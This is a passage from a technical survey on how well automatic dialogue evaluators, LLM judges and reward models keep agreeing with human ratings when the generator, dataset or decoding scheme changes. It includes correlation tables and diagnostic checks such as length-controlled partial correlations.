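ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.436 with human ratings on its own test set. It came closest to that on DSTC6, the only one of the six collections that comes from Twitter, but even there ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap, did better (0.332). ADEM also failed to compare generators. Its average scores for the 11 systems in DSTC6 had a correlation of 0.042 with average human ratings, compared with 0.954 across its original four response sources.

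Pooling does not explain these low figures. *GRADE* (2020), the source of three of the datasets, calculated ADEM's correlation separately for one retrieval model and one generative model on each dataset. Five of the six correlations were between −0.015 and 0.087, and only the sixth, 0.162, was statistically significant.

Much of ADEM's failure on these conversations seems to have come from its training data, though it seems that no version of ADEM would have been very good. Zhao and colleagues trained a version on their DailyDialog ratings, and it reached 0.34 on their test set, or 0.25 without the original human replies. The released ADEM got 0.064 on the DailyDialog replies of *GRADE*. The two tests used different replies, so the difference between these figures is not a transfer gap.

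ADEM did poorly on other tweets as well. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, applied it to Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. Its mean score for them was 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The mean was still 2.75 when they reversed the replies, and it rose to 3.03 when they replaced each reply with a copy of its context. Since ADEM didn't score the damaged replies lower, the problem wasn't only that all the real replies were good.

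### Three sets of replies to DailyDialog conversations

Yeh and colleagues found that an evaluator's performance can change considerably even when the conversations come from the same dataset. Three of their ten collections use DailyDialog contexts, and each was originally used to test a different evaluator: GRADE, HolisticEval or PredictiveEngage.

| Evaluator | GRADE's replies | HolisticEval's replies | PredictiveEngage's replies |
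|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.057 | 0.589 | 0.582 |
| USL-H | 0.108 | 0.486 | 0.688 |
| GRADE | 0.278 | 0.678 | 0.600 |
| DEB | 0.337 | 0.584 | 0.516 |
| HolisticEval | 0.025 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| PredictiveEngage | −0.133 | −0.033 | 0.429 |

USL-H was trained on DailyDialog conversations, so a change of topic can't explain its fall from 0.688 to 0.108. The collections differ in several other ways.

GRADE's 300 replies come from two Transformer models, one retrieval and one generative. Eight to ten crowdworkers rated each reply's coherence with the two preceding turns. HolisticEval's 200 replies come from an LSTM network, an older kind of generator. Its raters also judged coherence, but with only one preceding turn. PredictiveEngage contains 300 replies from another LSTM network and 300 human-written ones, each with one preceding turn, and its raters judged overall quality.

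The rating question is probably not the main cause. GRADE's and HolisticEval's raters both judged coherence, yet USR's correlation with the human scores was 0.057 on one collection and 0.589 on the other. The instructions may have differed, however, and HolisticEval's are not published. The number of raters doesn't explain the gap either, because averaging eight or more ratings should make the human scores more reliable and the correlation higher. The remaining explanations are the replies themselves and the extra turn of context.

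The replies in PredictiveEngage's collection were easy to separate. Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Engagement*, described most of the generated ones as completely off-topic. They tested a relevance model, trained to distinguish true next replies from random ones, and an engagement model, trained on ratings of how engaging whole conversations were and then on 300 replies to DailyDialog messages that crowdworkers had labelled engaging or not. Their Pearson correlations with human scores were:

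| Evaluator | 300 generated replies | 300 human-written replies | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Engagement | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The evaluator that worked better on one source's replies was nearly useless on the other's, even though both sources replied to the same messages. People's ratings depend mainly on relevance when most replies are off-topic, but on something else when nearly all are relevant. The relevance model gives almost all of those relevant replies a high score. This may be the most important result here for someone about to replace a poor generator with a good one, because an evaluator that learned the old ratings correctly can still fail when the new replies differ in quality for other reasons.

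The last column also shows that a correlation over a mixed set of replies can hide weak performance on some of them. The relevance model's correlation is 0.54 over all 600 replies but only 0.14 for half of them. USL-H's 0.688 comes from the same 600 replies, so part of it probably reflects an ability to distinguish human replies from those of an off-topic chatbot.

USL-H's design makes this plausible. *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2020) combines three scores between 0 and 1:

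$$s = \alpha_1 s_U + \alpha_2 s_S + \alpha_3 s_S s_L$$

Here $s_U$ measures whether a reply is understandable, $s_S$ whether it makes sense in context, and $s_L$ whether it is specific. The weights add up to 1. Because $s_L$ is multiplied by $s_S$, specificity adds little to the score of a reply that makes no sense. The model for $s_S$ was trained to distinguish true next replies from random ones, and the model for $s_U$ to distinguish normal sentences from ones whose words were shuffled, dropped or repeated. If every reply is fluent and on-topic, $s_U$ and $s_S$ are both close to 1 and only specificity can separate the replies. GRADE's raters judged coherence, and specific replies are not necessarily coherent.

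An experiment in *GRADE* partly supports this explanation. GRADE normally trains on wrong replies that resemble the true one. When the researchers used random wrong replies instead, its correlation for the generative model fell from 0.364 to 0.237, averaged over five training runs. For the retrieval model it hardly changed (0.227 to 0.225). DEB, which trained on wrong replies that people wrote to mislead, had the highest correlation of any measure on this collection. Difficult training examples therefore seem to help, though not with every generator.

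On GRADE's replies, USR and USL-H also ranked the two generators in the opposite order from people, as did 11 of the other 20 measures. This would have lowered their pooled correlations, so USR may be better at ranking replies from a single generator than its correlation of 0.057 suggests. With only two generators, the reversal could be chance, and it is a small mistake if people rated the generators almost equally.

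### Evaluators trained without human ratings

Yeh and colleagues argue against training evaluators on human ratings because such an evaluator may overfit to the topics and generators in its training data. They note that many newer measures avoid this by learning from unrated conversations. USL-H, GRADE, DEB and RUBER never used ratings of replies. USR did, despite the word "unsupervised" in its full title. Its component models learned from conversations alone, but the weights that combine them come from a regression on human scores of TopicalChat replies. *USR* then tested the measure on those same replies, and it beat every other measure on them in the later comparison.

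The comparison by Yeh and colleagues is of limited use to a developer who already has ratings, because few of its 23 measures were trained on people's judgments of individual dialogue replies. ADEM was trained on ratings of the replies' overall quality, DialogRPT on Reddit users' feedback, and PredictiveEngage partly on its 300 labelled replies. BLEURT was trained on ratings of translations. ADEM's failure fits the warning, but ADEM was also one of the few trained evaluators that did not start from a pretrained language model. The RoBERTa evaluator of Zhao and colleagues, which the comparison did not include, started from a pretrained model and was also trained on ratings. It had a correlation of at least 0.50 on the dataset it had not been trained on.

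Evaluators trained without human ratings may also fail to transfer to new kinds of conversation. MAUDE learned to distinguish true replies from false ones in PersonaChat conversations, and it seems to have become tied to that kind of conversation. Its correlation was 0.345 on USR's PersonaChat replies and 0.351 on ConvAI2, a dataset based on PersonaChat, but between −0.036 and 0.044 on TopicalChat, GRADE's DailyDialog replies and EmpatheticDialogue.

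GRADE, by contrast, was trained on DailyDialog but had higher correlations on the two unseen datasets. Its correlation within each generator, averaged over the two generators, was 0.294 on DailyDialog, 0.579 on ConvAI2 and 0.298 on EmpatheticDialogue. *GRADE* presents this as evidence that the evaluator adapts easily to unseen datasets. But ConvAI2's replies seem to have been easier to rank, because BERTScore also rose, from 0.168 on DailyDialog to 0.290 on ConvAI2. BERTScore compares a reply with the reference response and is not trained on any of these datasets. Difficulty may therefore explain part of GRADE's improvement, though probably not all of it. The EmpatheticDialogue result is better evidence of transfer, since GRADE held steady there while BERTScore fell to 0.041.

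GRADE also outperformed MAUDE on ConvAI2, even though MAUDE had been trained on closely related conversations. A well-designed evaluator can therefore beat a poorer one whose training data is closer to the test data. However, nobody trained GRADE on ConvAI2, so its transfer gap there is unknown.

Yeh and colleagues found that most measures did best on the data their developers had first tested them on. They suggest that this is partly because the training conversations matched those data and partly because the developers chose designs and settings that suited them. A developer who tries many versions of an evaluator on replies from one generator and keeps the best can fit it to that generator without training on those replies.

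### Retrieval and generative models

Yeh and colleagues also found that most measures did about equally well on replies from retrieval models and generative models, with a few exceptions. USR had a correlation of 0.402 for retrieval models and 0.130 for generative ones, and GRADE had correlations of 0.435 and 0.300. FlowScore did better on generative models, with a correlation of 0.236, compared with −0.059 for retrieval models. Yeh and colleagues suggested that generated replies may be longer and more complex.

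This would be useful to know when replacing one type with the other, but the two groups also contain different conversations. Many of the retrieved replies come from ConvAI2, where USR and GRADE did well on everything. The separate results in *GRADE* avoid the problem, because both types of model reply to conversations from the same dataset:

| Dataset | GRADE on the retrieval model | GRADE on the generative model |
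|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.261 | 0.358 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.535 | 0.606 |
| EmpatheticDialogue | 0.375 | 0.257 |

GRADE did better on the generative model in two of the three datasets. On ConvAI2, the *GRADE* paper also tested a stronger retrieval model and a stronger generative model, and the correlations were nearly equal (0.502 and 0.487). So GRADE's apparent advantage with retrieved replies may come mostly from the mix of datasets.

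FlowScore's figures are even harder to compare with the others. It can only score conversations of more than three turns, which excludes all of GRADE's datasets and therefore most of the retrieved replies. Its result for retrieval models probably comes from 60 replies by one model on PersonaChat.

### Prompted language models on unseen conversations

More recent work compares trained evaluators with language models that follow written instructions. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) describes an entry in a competition to score whole conversations on ten qualities. Its regression and classification models agreed well with human ratings on the validation data but less well on the unseen test data, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. The performance of their prompted language model dropped less, and improved on some qualities.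 None of their systems beat the average correlation of the organisers' baseline, a prompted Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

A prompted model isn't trained on labels for one generator's responses, but its agreement with people can still vary greatly between datasets. *ChatChecker* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate whole conversations. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.683 on 125 casual conversations, but 0.268, 0.253 and 0.222 on three sets of 100 task-oriented conversations, two in English and one in Chinese. The human ratings also differed, measuring overall quality for the casual conversations and user satisfaction for the task-oriented ones. The drop is too large to be chance, since even the highest of the three lower correlations has a 95 percent interval of about 0.08 to 0.44. But without an evaluator trained on satisfaction ratings for comparison, it's impossible to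 tell whether GPT-4o judged the task-oriented conversations badly or whether satisfaction is hard to predict from the text.

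## Newer and stronger generators

A developer who reuses an evaluator usually has labels for an older generator and wants to score a better one. Singh and colleagues trained some judges on weak models' answers and others on strong models' answers, then tested every judge on both.

### Judges trained on weak or strong answers

The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and psychology. Nine language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered each question 20 times. The models fell into two clear groups. On the maths problems, four weak models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were right in 17 to 26 percent of attempts, while five strong models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right in 42 to 50 percent. "Strong" is relative here, since all nine date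 from 2024 or early 2025.

Each training example was a question with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. An answer key showed which was correct, so the study needed no human labels. Singh and colleagues built judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, and trained each with SFT, with DPO, and with the two combined. The judges learned from correct and incorrect verdicts written by GPT-4o. Each maths judge trained on 70,000 pairs and each multiple-choice judge on 10,000. Each test set had 2,500 pairs.

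The score is *consistent accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. A consistent accuracy of 71.4 percent corresponds to an ordinary accuracy between 71.4 and 85.7 percent, because the judge may have been right in one of the two orders on the other pairs. A gain in consistent accuracy can therefore come from better judgment or from less sensitivity to order, and the published results don't separate the two.

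### One judge in detail

These are the results for Mistral Small 24B with combined training, on maths problems that were not in its training set:

| | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 40.75 | 38.03 |
| Trained on weak answers | 71.41 | 65.21 |
| Trained on strong answers | 68.52 | 71.14 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures, each of which subtracts one of the trained judges' scores from another:

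| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Weak-trained judge: strong answers minus weak answers | 65.21 − 71.41 = −6.20 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Strong answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | 71.14 − 65.21 = 5.93 |
| BackCompatibility | Weak answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | 68.52 − 71.41 = −2.89 |
| CompatibilityShift | Strong-trained judge: weak answers minus strong answers | 68.52 − 71.14 = −2.62 |

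RefreshAdvantage is the transfer gap for a move from weak to strong generators. BackCompatibility is the negative of the gap for a move from strong to weak generators.

The judge trained on weak answers probably dropped 6.20 points partly because strong answers are harder to judge, since the untrained model also scored 2.72 points lower on them. This difficulty can't explain the 5.93-point gain from retraining on strong answers. That gain may come partly from training on the same kind of answers as the test, and partly from strong answers being better training material for judging any answer.

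The four scores are enough to separate these effects, assuming that the effects add up and that matching is worth the same in both directions. Let $m$ be the benefit of matching training to test, $d$ the extra difficulty of strong answers, and $q$ the general benefit of training on strong answers. Then

$$m + d = 6.20 \qquad m + q = 5.93 \qquad m - q = 2.89 \qquad m - d = 2.62$$

and so $m = 4.41$, $d = 1.79$ and $q = 1.52$. On these assumptions, the mismatch accounts for about 70 percent of the old judge's drop and difficulty for the rest.

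The same calculation, averaged over all nine maths judges, gives 2.6 points for matching, 1.0 for difficulty and 1.5 for better training material. The three untrained models dropped by 3.5 points on average, much more than the 1.0 attributed to difficulty. An untrained judge's drop may therefore overstate how much harder the new answers are for a trained judge.

### Results for all the judges

The next table shows each judge's transfer gap in percentage points. A positive number means the judge trained on the kind of answer being tested did better.

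| Questions and judge | Strong answers: SFT | Strong: DPO | Strong: both | Weak answers: SFT | Weak: DPO | Weak: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama 8B | 0.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Maths, Ministral 8B | 2.0 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Maths, Mistral 24B | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice, Ministral 8B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
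| Multiple choice, Mistral 24B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1.4 |

All 15 gaps on strong answers are positive, and they average 3.5 points. If only one of the two judges is right on a quarter of the 2,500 pairs, the standard error of a gap is about 1 point. Most of the SFT gaps could therefore be due to chance, but most of the gaps for DPO and combined training are too large for that.

On weak answers the average gap is only 0.4 points, and seven of the 15 gaps are negative. On the multiple-choice questions, judges trained on strong answers were on average slightly better even at judging weak answers than judges trained on weak ones. A developer who switches to a smaller, cheaper generator may therefore lose little by keeping a judge trained on the stronger one's answers.

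These figures come from the paper's full table of results, which differs from its text in places. In the text, Singh and colleagues report that the largest gain from retraining was 7.6 points, for the 24-billion-parameter judge with DPO, and conclude that larger judges benefit more from new data. In the table, that judge gained 4.4 points, and the Ministral judge gained 7.6 with combined training. The smaller Llama judge gained 7.0 points with DPO, so the results don't support the conclusion about size.

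The choice of judge mattered more than the age of the training answers. The 24-billion-parameter judge, trained on weak answers with the combined method, was right on 65.2 percent of the strong maths pairs. The Ministral judge reached only 60.9 percent, though it was trained on strong answers with the same method. The training method made an even larger difference. The Llama judge reached 55.3 percent with combined training on weak answers, compared with 42.2 percent with SFT on strong ones. A developer whose old evaluator does poorly on a new generator should therefore check whether the base model or the training method is the problem before paying for new labels.

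### Further training on strong answers

Singh and colleagues also tried updating the old judges instead of replacing them. They took the DPO judges trained on weak maths answers and trained them on strong answers for one more pass through the data. The judges trained on strong answers from the start had three passes. Consistent accuracy on strong answers to new problems was:

| Judge | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
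|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Further training closed nearly half of the gap for the Llama judge, none of it for the Ministral judge and about a sixth for the Mistral judge. According to the table, retraining from scratch still has an advantage over further training of 4.3 points for the Ministral judge and 3.7 for the Mistral judge, although Singh and colleagues conclude in the text that it has almost none. Their near-zero values seem to come from subtracting each judge's accuracy before further training from its accuracy afterward, which gives 0.0 and 0.7. If so, the small values mean that further training achieved very little for these two judges.

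The update did help all three judges on new answers to problems from the training set, by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Two of them apparently learned something about strong answers that they could not apply to new problems. One pass may also have been too short. Singh and colleagues tried another setting that let the update change the judges more, but it left the Ministral and Mistral judges 1.7 and 3.0 points worse on strong answers than before the update.

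None of these answers were conversational replies, and both answers in each pair came from the same model. The study is therefore closest to choosing among one generator's candidates and provides no evidence about ranking two generators. A maths answer is wrong if it doesn't match the key, whichever model wrote it, but the faults that separate good chatbot replies from bad ones can change as chatbots improve.

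### How chatbots' faults have changed

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, argue that the usual test sets for dialogue evaluators are out of date. FED, one of the most widely used, contains conversations with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku. In one, a person says they are chatting with clients on the internet, and the other speaker asks what service they provide. Mitsuku's next line is "Is there only one?" GPT-4 rated this line 2 out of 5 overall, compared with 5 for a reply from Claude 3 Haiku and 4 for one from Llama 3 70B. It gave all three the top score for fluency.

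In a follow-up, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, examined 100 conversations from SODA, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. They compared the faults they found with an earlier analysis of chatbots from before 2022:

| Fault | SODA | Older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Incoherent or contradictory | 14% | 15% |
| Lacks common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Repetitive | 8% | 7% |
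| Irrelevant | 0% | 48% |
| Not fluent | 0% | 1% |
| Other | 6% | 13% |

By these figures, 53 percent of the older chatbots' replies had a fault and 48 percent were irrelevant. An evaluator that detected only irrelevance would have caught about nine in ten of their faulty replies, but almost none of those in SODA. This fits the earlier result of Ghazarian and colleagues, whose relevance model worked on off-topic generated replies but hardly at all on human ones.

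The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different annotators, and because people talked to the older chatbots, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote whole conversations by itself. Fluency is also a poor example of the change, since only 1 percent of the older replies had fluency faults. Contradictions were about equally common in both groups, so an evaluator trained to recognise them in older replies may still be useful.

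### Evaluators on newer conversations

In their first paper, Mendonça and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the remaining faults. Three experts from their laboratory rated 100 SODA conversations, and none found any fluency problems. GPT-4's judgments, with three different prompts, correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the experts' coherence labels, 0.34 to 0.43 with their common-sense labels and about 0.38 with their overall ratings. GPT-3.5 did about as well on coherence (0.18 to 0.27).

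Individual experts' ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.74 with the experts' average, but this overstates their agreement because the average includes each expert's own ratings. The experts rated most conversations as coherent, so a few mistakes about the incoherent ones could lower the evaluators' correlations considerably. With 100 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.25 runs from about 0.06 to 0.43. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 missed many of the faults, but too imprecise to show which prompt was better.

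For a larger test, Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 122,648 replies in 10,000 SODA conversations and list the faults in each. The resulting dataset, Soda-Eval, cost slightly less than a cent per reply. In a check on 100 replies, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average of five annotators, close to the 0.75 for a typical annotator. Annotators accepted 86 percent of the faults that GPT-4 had listed in a further 200 replies.

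The table compares evaluators on Soda-Eval with the same evaluators on two older test sets that have human labels. The figures are rank correlations for overall quality:

| Evaluator | Soda-Eval | FED | DSTC10 (TopicalChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, a trained text evaluator | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Phi-3-mini, prompted | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Phi-3-mini, trained on Soda-Eval | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
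| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Soda-Eval | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | 0.59 | 0.41 |

All the evaluators without Soda-Eval training did much worse on Soda-Eval than on FED, with GPT-3.5's correlation falling from 0.56 to 0.30. The newer replies may not be the cause, because most of these evaluators did about equally badly on DSTC10, whose replies are also older. Only UniEval was clearly worse on Soda-Eval than on both FED and DSTC10. About 81 percent of Soda-Eval's replies are rated highly, which leaves little variation to rank, and the labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. The low correlations show that Soda-Eval is a hard test, but not that evaluators of older chatbots lose accuracy on newer ones.

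Training on Soda-Eval roughly doubled the correlation for Phi-3-mini. Across three models, including Qwen1.5 4B, it also improved five of the six rank correlations on older replies. Singh and colleagues similarly found that judges trained on strong answers still work on weak ones. However, Mendonça and colleagues did not train the same models on ratings of the older replies, so it's unclear how much better that would have worked.

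The table also fits the finding in Huang, Bu and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuned judges can beat GPT-4 on tests similar to their training data but generalize less well. The trained Phi-3-mini did far better than GPT-3.5 on Soda-Eval (0.59 against 0.30) but worse on FED (0.49 against 0.56).

Current judges are much stronger than any of these models. Even so, the best judge in Han and Kim's study ranked newer chatbots well but agreed poorly with individual votes, so a current judge may be good enough to compare chatbots but poor at choosing which reply to send.

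### Reward models on another preference dataset

A newer generator often comes with new users and new labelling rules as well. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. Three datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness. The table shows how often a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on one helpfulness dataset's own labels, chose the preferred response:

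| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The differences within each column are the transfer gaps. On Anthropic Helpful, for example, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was 11.7 points worse than one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model trained on HelpSteer3 had about half the other model's advantage over guessing. On UltraFeedback, the gaps were only 3.8 and 5.8 points.

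The gap averaged 5.2 points across all six datasets and two base models, but it was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, reward models trained on the other two datasets did 3.4 to 7.3 points better than those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Noisier training labels may explain this, but the accuracies alone can't show the reason.

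The datasets differ in more than their responses. Preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, against 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long. People labelled both of those datasets, whereas UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. The standard for a better response may also differ between datasets. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes. The gaps they report show the risk of replacing the whole dataset, and would probably overstate the loss from changing only the generator.

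The study mainly examined what happens when a smaller model provides the training labels. Le and colleagues trained small reward models on half of each dataset's labels, then used them to label the other half for the larger models. On unfamiliar datasets, the larger models' scores dropped only 1.15 points more than when they were trained on the original labels. The change of dataset therefore hurt performance much more than the quality of the labels did.

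They also tried to reduce the loss with a method called ANCHOR, which penalizes the reward model during training if its internal vectors for a response move far from those of the pretrained model. The penalty is meant to keep knowledge that applies to other datasets. Under the small model's labels, the average gap fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points. But one of the hardest cases got worse. A Qwen3 8B reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8 percent on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR and 59.4 percent without it, while a matching model scored 71.3 percent.

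### Judges and related generators

A judge may also favour an upgraded generator's replies if that generator is the judge's own base model or a closely related one. Singh and colleagues never let a judge score answers from its own base model, so their results leave out this risk. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of story writing, cites earlier findings that judges prefer answers from related models and score predictable text higher than people do.

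The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to each token. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and at one tenth it is 10. Models with similar training data tend to give high probabilities to the same wording, so a preference for low perplexity could explain why judges favour related models.

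The same preference could affect scores when only the decoding scheme changes, because a related judge should usually assign higher probability to greedy replies than to sampled ones. If it raises their scores for that reason, it will overrate greedy search.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also tests whether training a language model to follow instructions and human preferences makes it favor predictable writing more. It compares base models from two families with versions that had further training. For all ten prompts in both families, the trained versions' stories were more predictable to their family's trained model than the base model's stories were. But when judging which of two stories was more creative, no trained version preferred the predictable story more strongly than its base model did.

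Every trained judge failed a basic competence check that both base models passed, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. On scrambled text, some favoured one of the two answer positions. A judge that chooses by position will show little preference for either predictable or good writing.

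## How the ranking fails and how to detect it

In many ranking failures, the scores depend on something that was useful, or at least harmless, on the old generator's replies. For example, a judge that gives higher scores to predictable wording may do little harm until a developer changes the decoding scheme.

### Two kinds of change

A new generator can change how often a feature occurs, or what the feature indicates about quality. Let $x$ stand for the features that affect an evaluator's scores, such as length, and $h$ for the human rating. For each generator,

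$$p(x, h) = p(x)\,p(h \mid x)$$

and either factor can change. Suppose most of the old generator's replies are short, and people give short replies an average of 3 and long ones an average of 4. The evaluator learns to score long replies higher. If the new generator writes mostly long replies but these averages stay the same, only $p(x)$ has changed. The evaluator is still right to put long replies above short ones, though it may be poor at ranking long replies against each other because it trained on so few. If the new generator's long replies ramble and people give them a 2, $p(h \mid x)$ has changed and the evaluator's order is wrong.

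A developer can detect the first change without labels by comparing the lengths of old and new replies. The second may leave both the lengths and the scores looking the same as before, so detecting it requires human ratings, though a small number may be enough.

The second kind of change can happen only if the evaluator's features miss something relevant in the text. Raters who don't know which generator wrote a reply should, on average, give the same text in the same context the same rating, so an evaluator that used everything relevant in the text would be affected only by the first kind.

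### Shortcut features

Length is an obvious example of a feature that predicts ratings without being what people are rating. On ADEM's test set, Lowe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between a reply's length and its human rating. None of the word-overlap measures they tested got above 0.147, so counting words would have beaten them all. (The direction is unclear. They write that people prefer shorter replies, but the published figure is positive.)

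Lowe and colleagues tried to keep ADEM from using reply length. They sorted the training replies into bins by length and rating, then oversampled some bins so that length no longer predicted the rating. This may not have worked completely. They later examined three randomly chosen replies that ADEM had overrated. Two were unrelated to their contexts, and Lowe and colleagues suspected that ADEM had scored them highly because they were short. Oversampling also works only for features that the developer has thought of.

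Formatting can also inflate an evaluator's correlation with human ratings. Lowe and colleagues re-examined an earlier set of rated tweets in which every message began with a speaker marker. When they removed the markers, the correlations between word-overlap scores and human ratings almost disappeared. The scores had counted the markers as words shared by the reply and the reference response.

One check needs no labels: calculate the correlation between the evaluator's scores and reply length for each generator. A much stronger correlation on the new replies is a warning. Another check uses the old labels to see how much agreement remains after accounting for length. If $r_{sh}$ is the correlation between evaluator and human scores, and $r_{sl}$ and $r_{hl}$ are their correlations with length, the remaining correlation is

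$$r_{sh \cdot l} = \frac{r_{sh} - r_{sl}\,r_{hl}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sl}^2)(1 - r_{hl}^2)}}$$

An evaluator's scores may correlate at 0.40 with human ratings and at 0.8 with reply length. If the human ratings correlate at 0.5 with length, the partial correlation between scores and ratings, controlling for length, is zero, and the evaluator adds nothing to what a word count already predicts. To test for an effect of formatting, the developer can strip it from all the replies, score them again and see whether the ranking changes.

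### Bunched scores

On the test replies of Zhao and colleagues, ADEM's scores varied much less than people's (standard deviations of 0.51 and 1.42). Lowe and colleagues blamed the squared-error training, and the arithmetic supports them. If such training works as intended, each score is the average rating of all replies with the same features, and the standard deviations of the evaluator's scores and the human scores satisfy

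$$\sigma_s = r\,\sigma_h$$

where $r$ is their correlation. ADEM's correlation was 0.34, which gives 0.48. Its narrow range was therefore about right for an evaluator that could predict so little, and stretching the scores would not have changed the order of any replies.

The scores from Zhao and colleagues' RoBERTa evaluator had a standard deviation of 1.26, almost as large as that of people's scores, which they considered an advantage. By the same formula, the standard deviation should be only 0.91, given the evaluator's correlation of 0.64 with people's scores. The evaluator ranked replies much better than ADEM did, but its highest and lowest scores were probably too extreme.

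Sai and colleagues argued instead that ADEM's scores fall in a narrow range because its formula, which multiplies vectors together, forces the response vectors to point in similar directions. On 200,000 tweets, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with their mean, where 1 would indicate identical directions. But training ADEM on ratings can't have pulled the vectors together, because the network that produces them stayed fixed during that training. Larger numbers in ADEM's two matrices would also have spread the scores out.

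Their stronger point about the formula is that, for a given context and reference response, the score is a linear function of the response vector. If a reply's vector lies halfway between those of two good replies, its score must be halfway between their scores, even if the reply is nonsense.

If scores fall in a narrower range on a new generator's replies, either the replies are more alike or the evaluator is worse at telling them apart. To find out which, the developer can have people compare the highest-scored and lowest-scored candidates in each of 50 contexts. Frequent ties suggest that the replies are alike. Clear preferences that contradict the evaluator half the time suggest that it can't rank them. If people agree with the evaluator in 75 percent of contexts, 50 comparisons have about a 95 percent chance of distinguishing the evaluator from random guessing.

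### Dependence on the reference response

In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, ADEM's scores bunched for a reason unrelated to how varied the replies were. When they removed the 13 human-written replies from their 90 test replies, the standard deviation of ADEM's scores fell from 0.51 to 0.30, while that of the human ratings hardly moved (1.42 to 1.40). The Pearson correlations changed as follows:

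| Evaluator | All 90 replies | Without the 13 human-written replies |
|---|---|---|
| ADEM | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| ADEM, reference part only | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| ADEM, context part only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| RUBER | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| RUBER, reference part only | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| RUBER, context part only | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa evaluator (no reference) | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The human-written reply to each context was presumably also the reference response. If so, the reference parts were comparing those 13 replies with themselves, which makes high scores easy. The reference parts were much less useful among the other 77 replies. With so few replies, each figure is imprecise (the 95 percent interval for 0.12 runs from about −0.11 to 0.33), but both reference parts got worse when the 13 were excluded, and neither context part did.

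A new generator will rarely reproduce the reference response word for word, so a test set that includes the reference among the replies to be ranked makes this kind of evaluator look better than it will be in use. Removing those copies from the test set requires no new labels. The developer can also replace the reference with another good reply to the same context, which should hardly change the ranking.

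Sai and colleagues tried a harsher version of this second check by undertraining a chatbot so that its replies would be poor. ADEM gave these replies an average score of 2.64 with human-written replies as references. When they swapped the two, ADEM gave the human replies an average of 2.60, although a person would have recognised the better reply whichever one served as the reference.

### Small edits

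A developer can also damage replies on purpose, because the correct result is then known without asking anyone. Sai and colleagues did this with their highly rated Twitter replies. For some of the edits they also had people rate 150 of the altered replies:

| Change to the reply | Human average | ADEM average | ADEM scored it above the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation removed | 4.83 | 2.85 | 64% |
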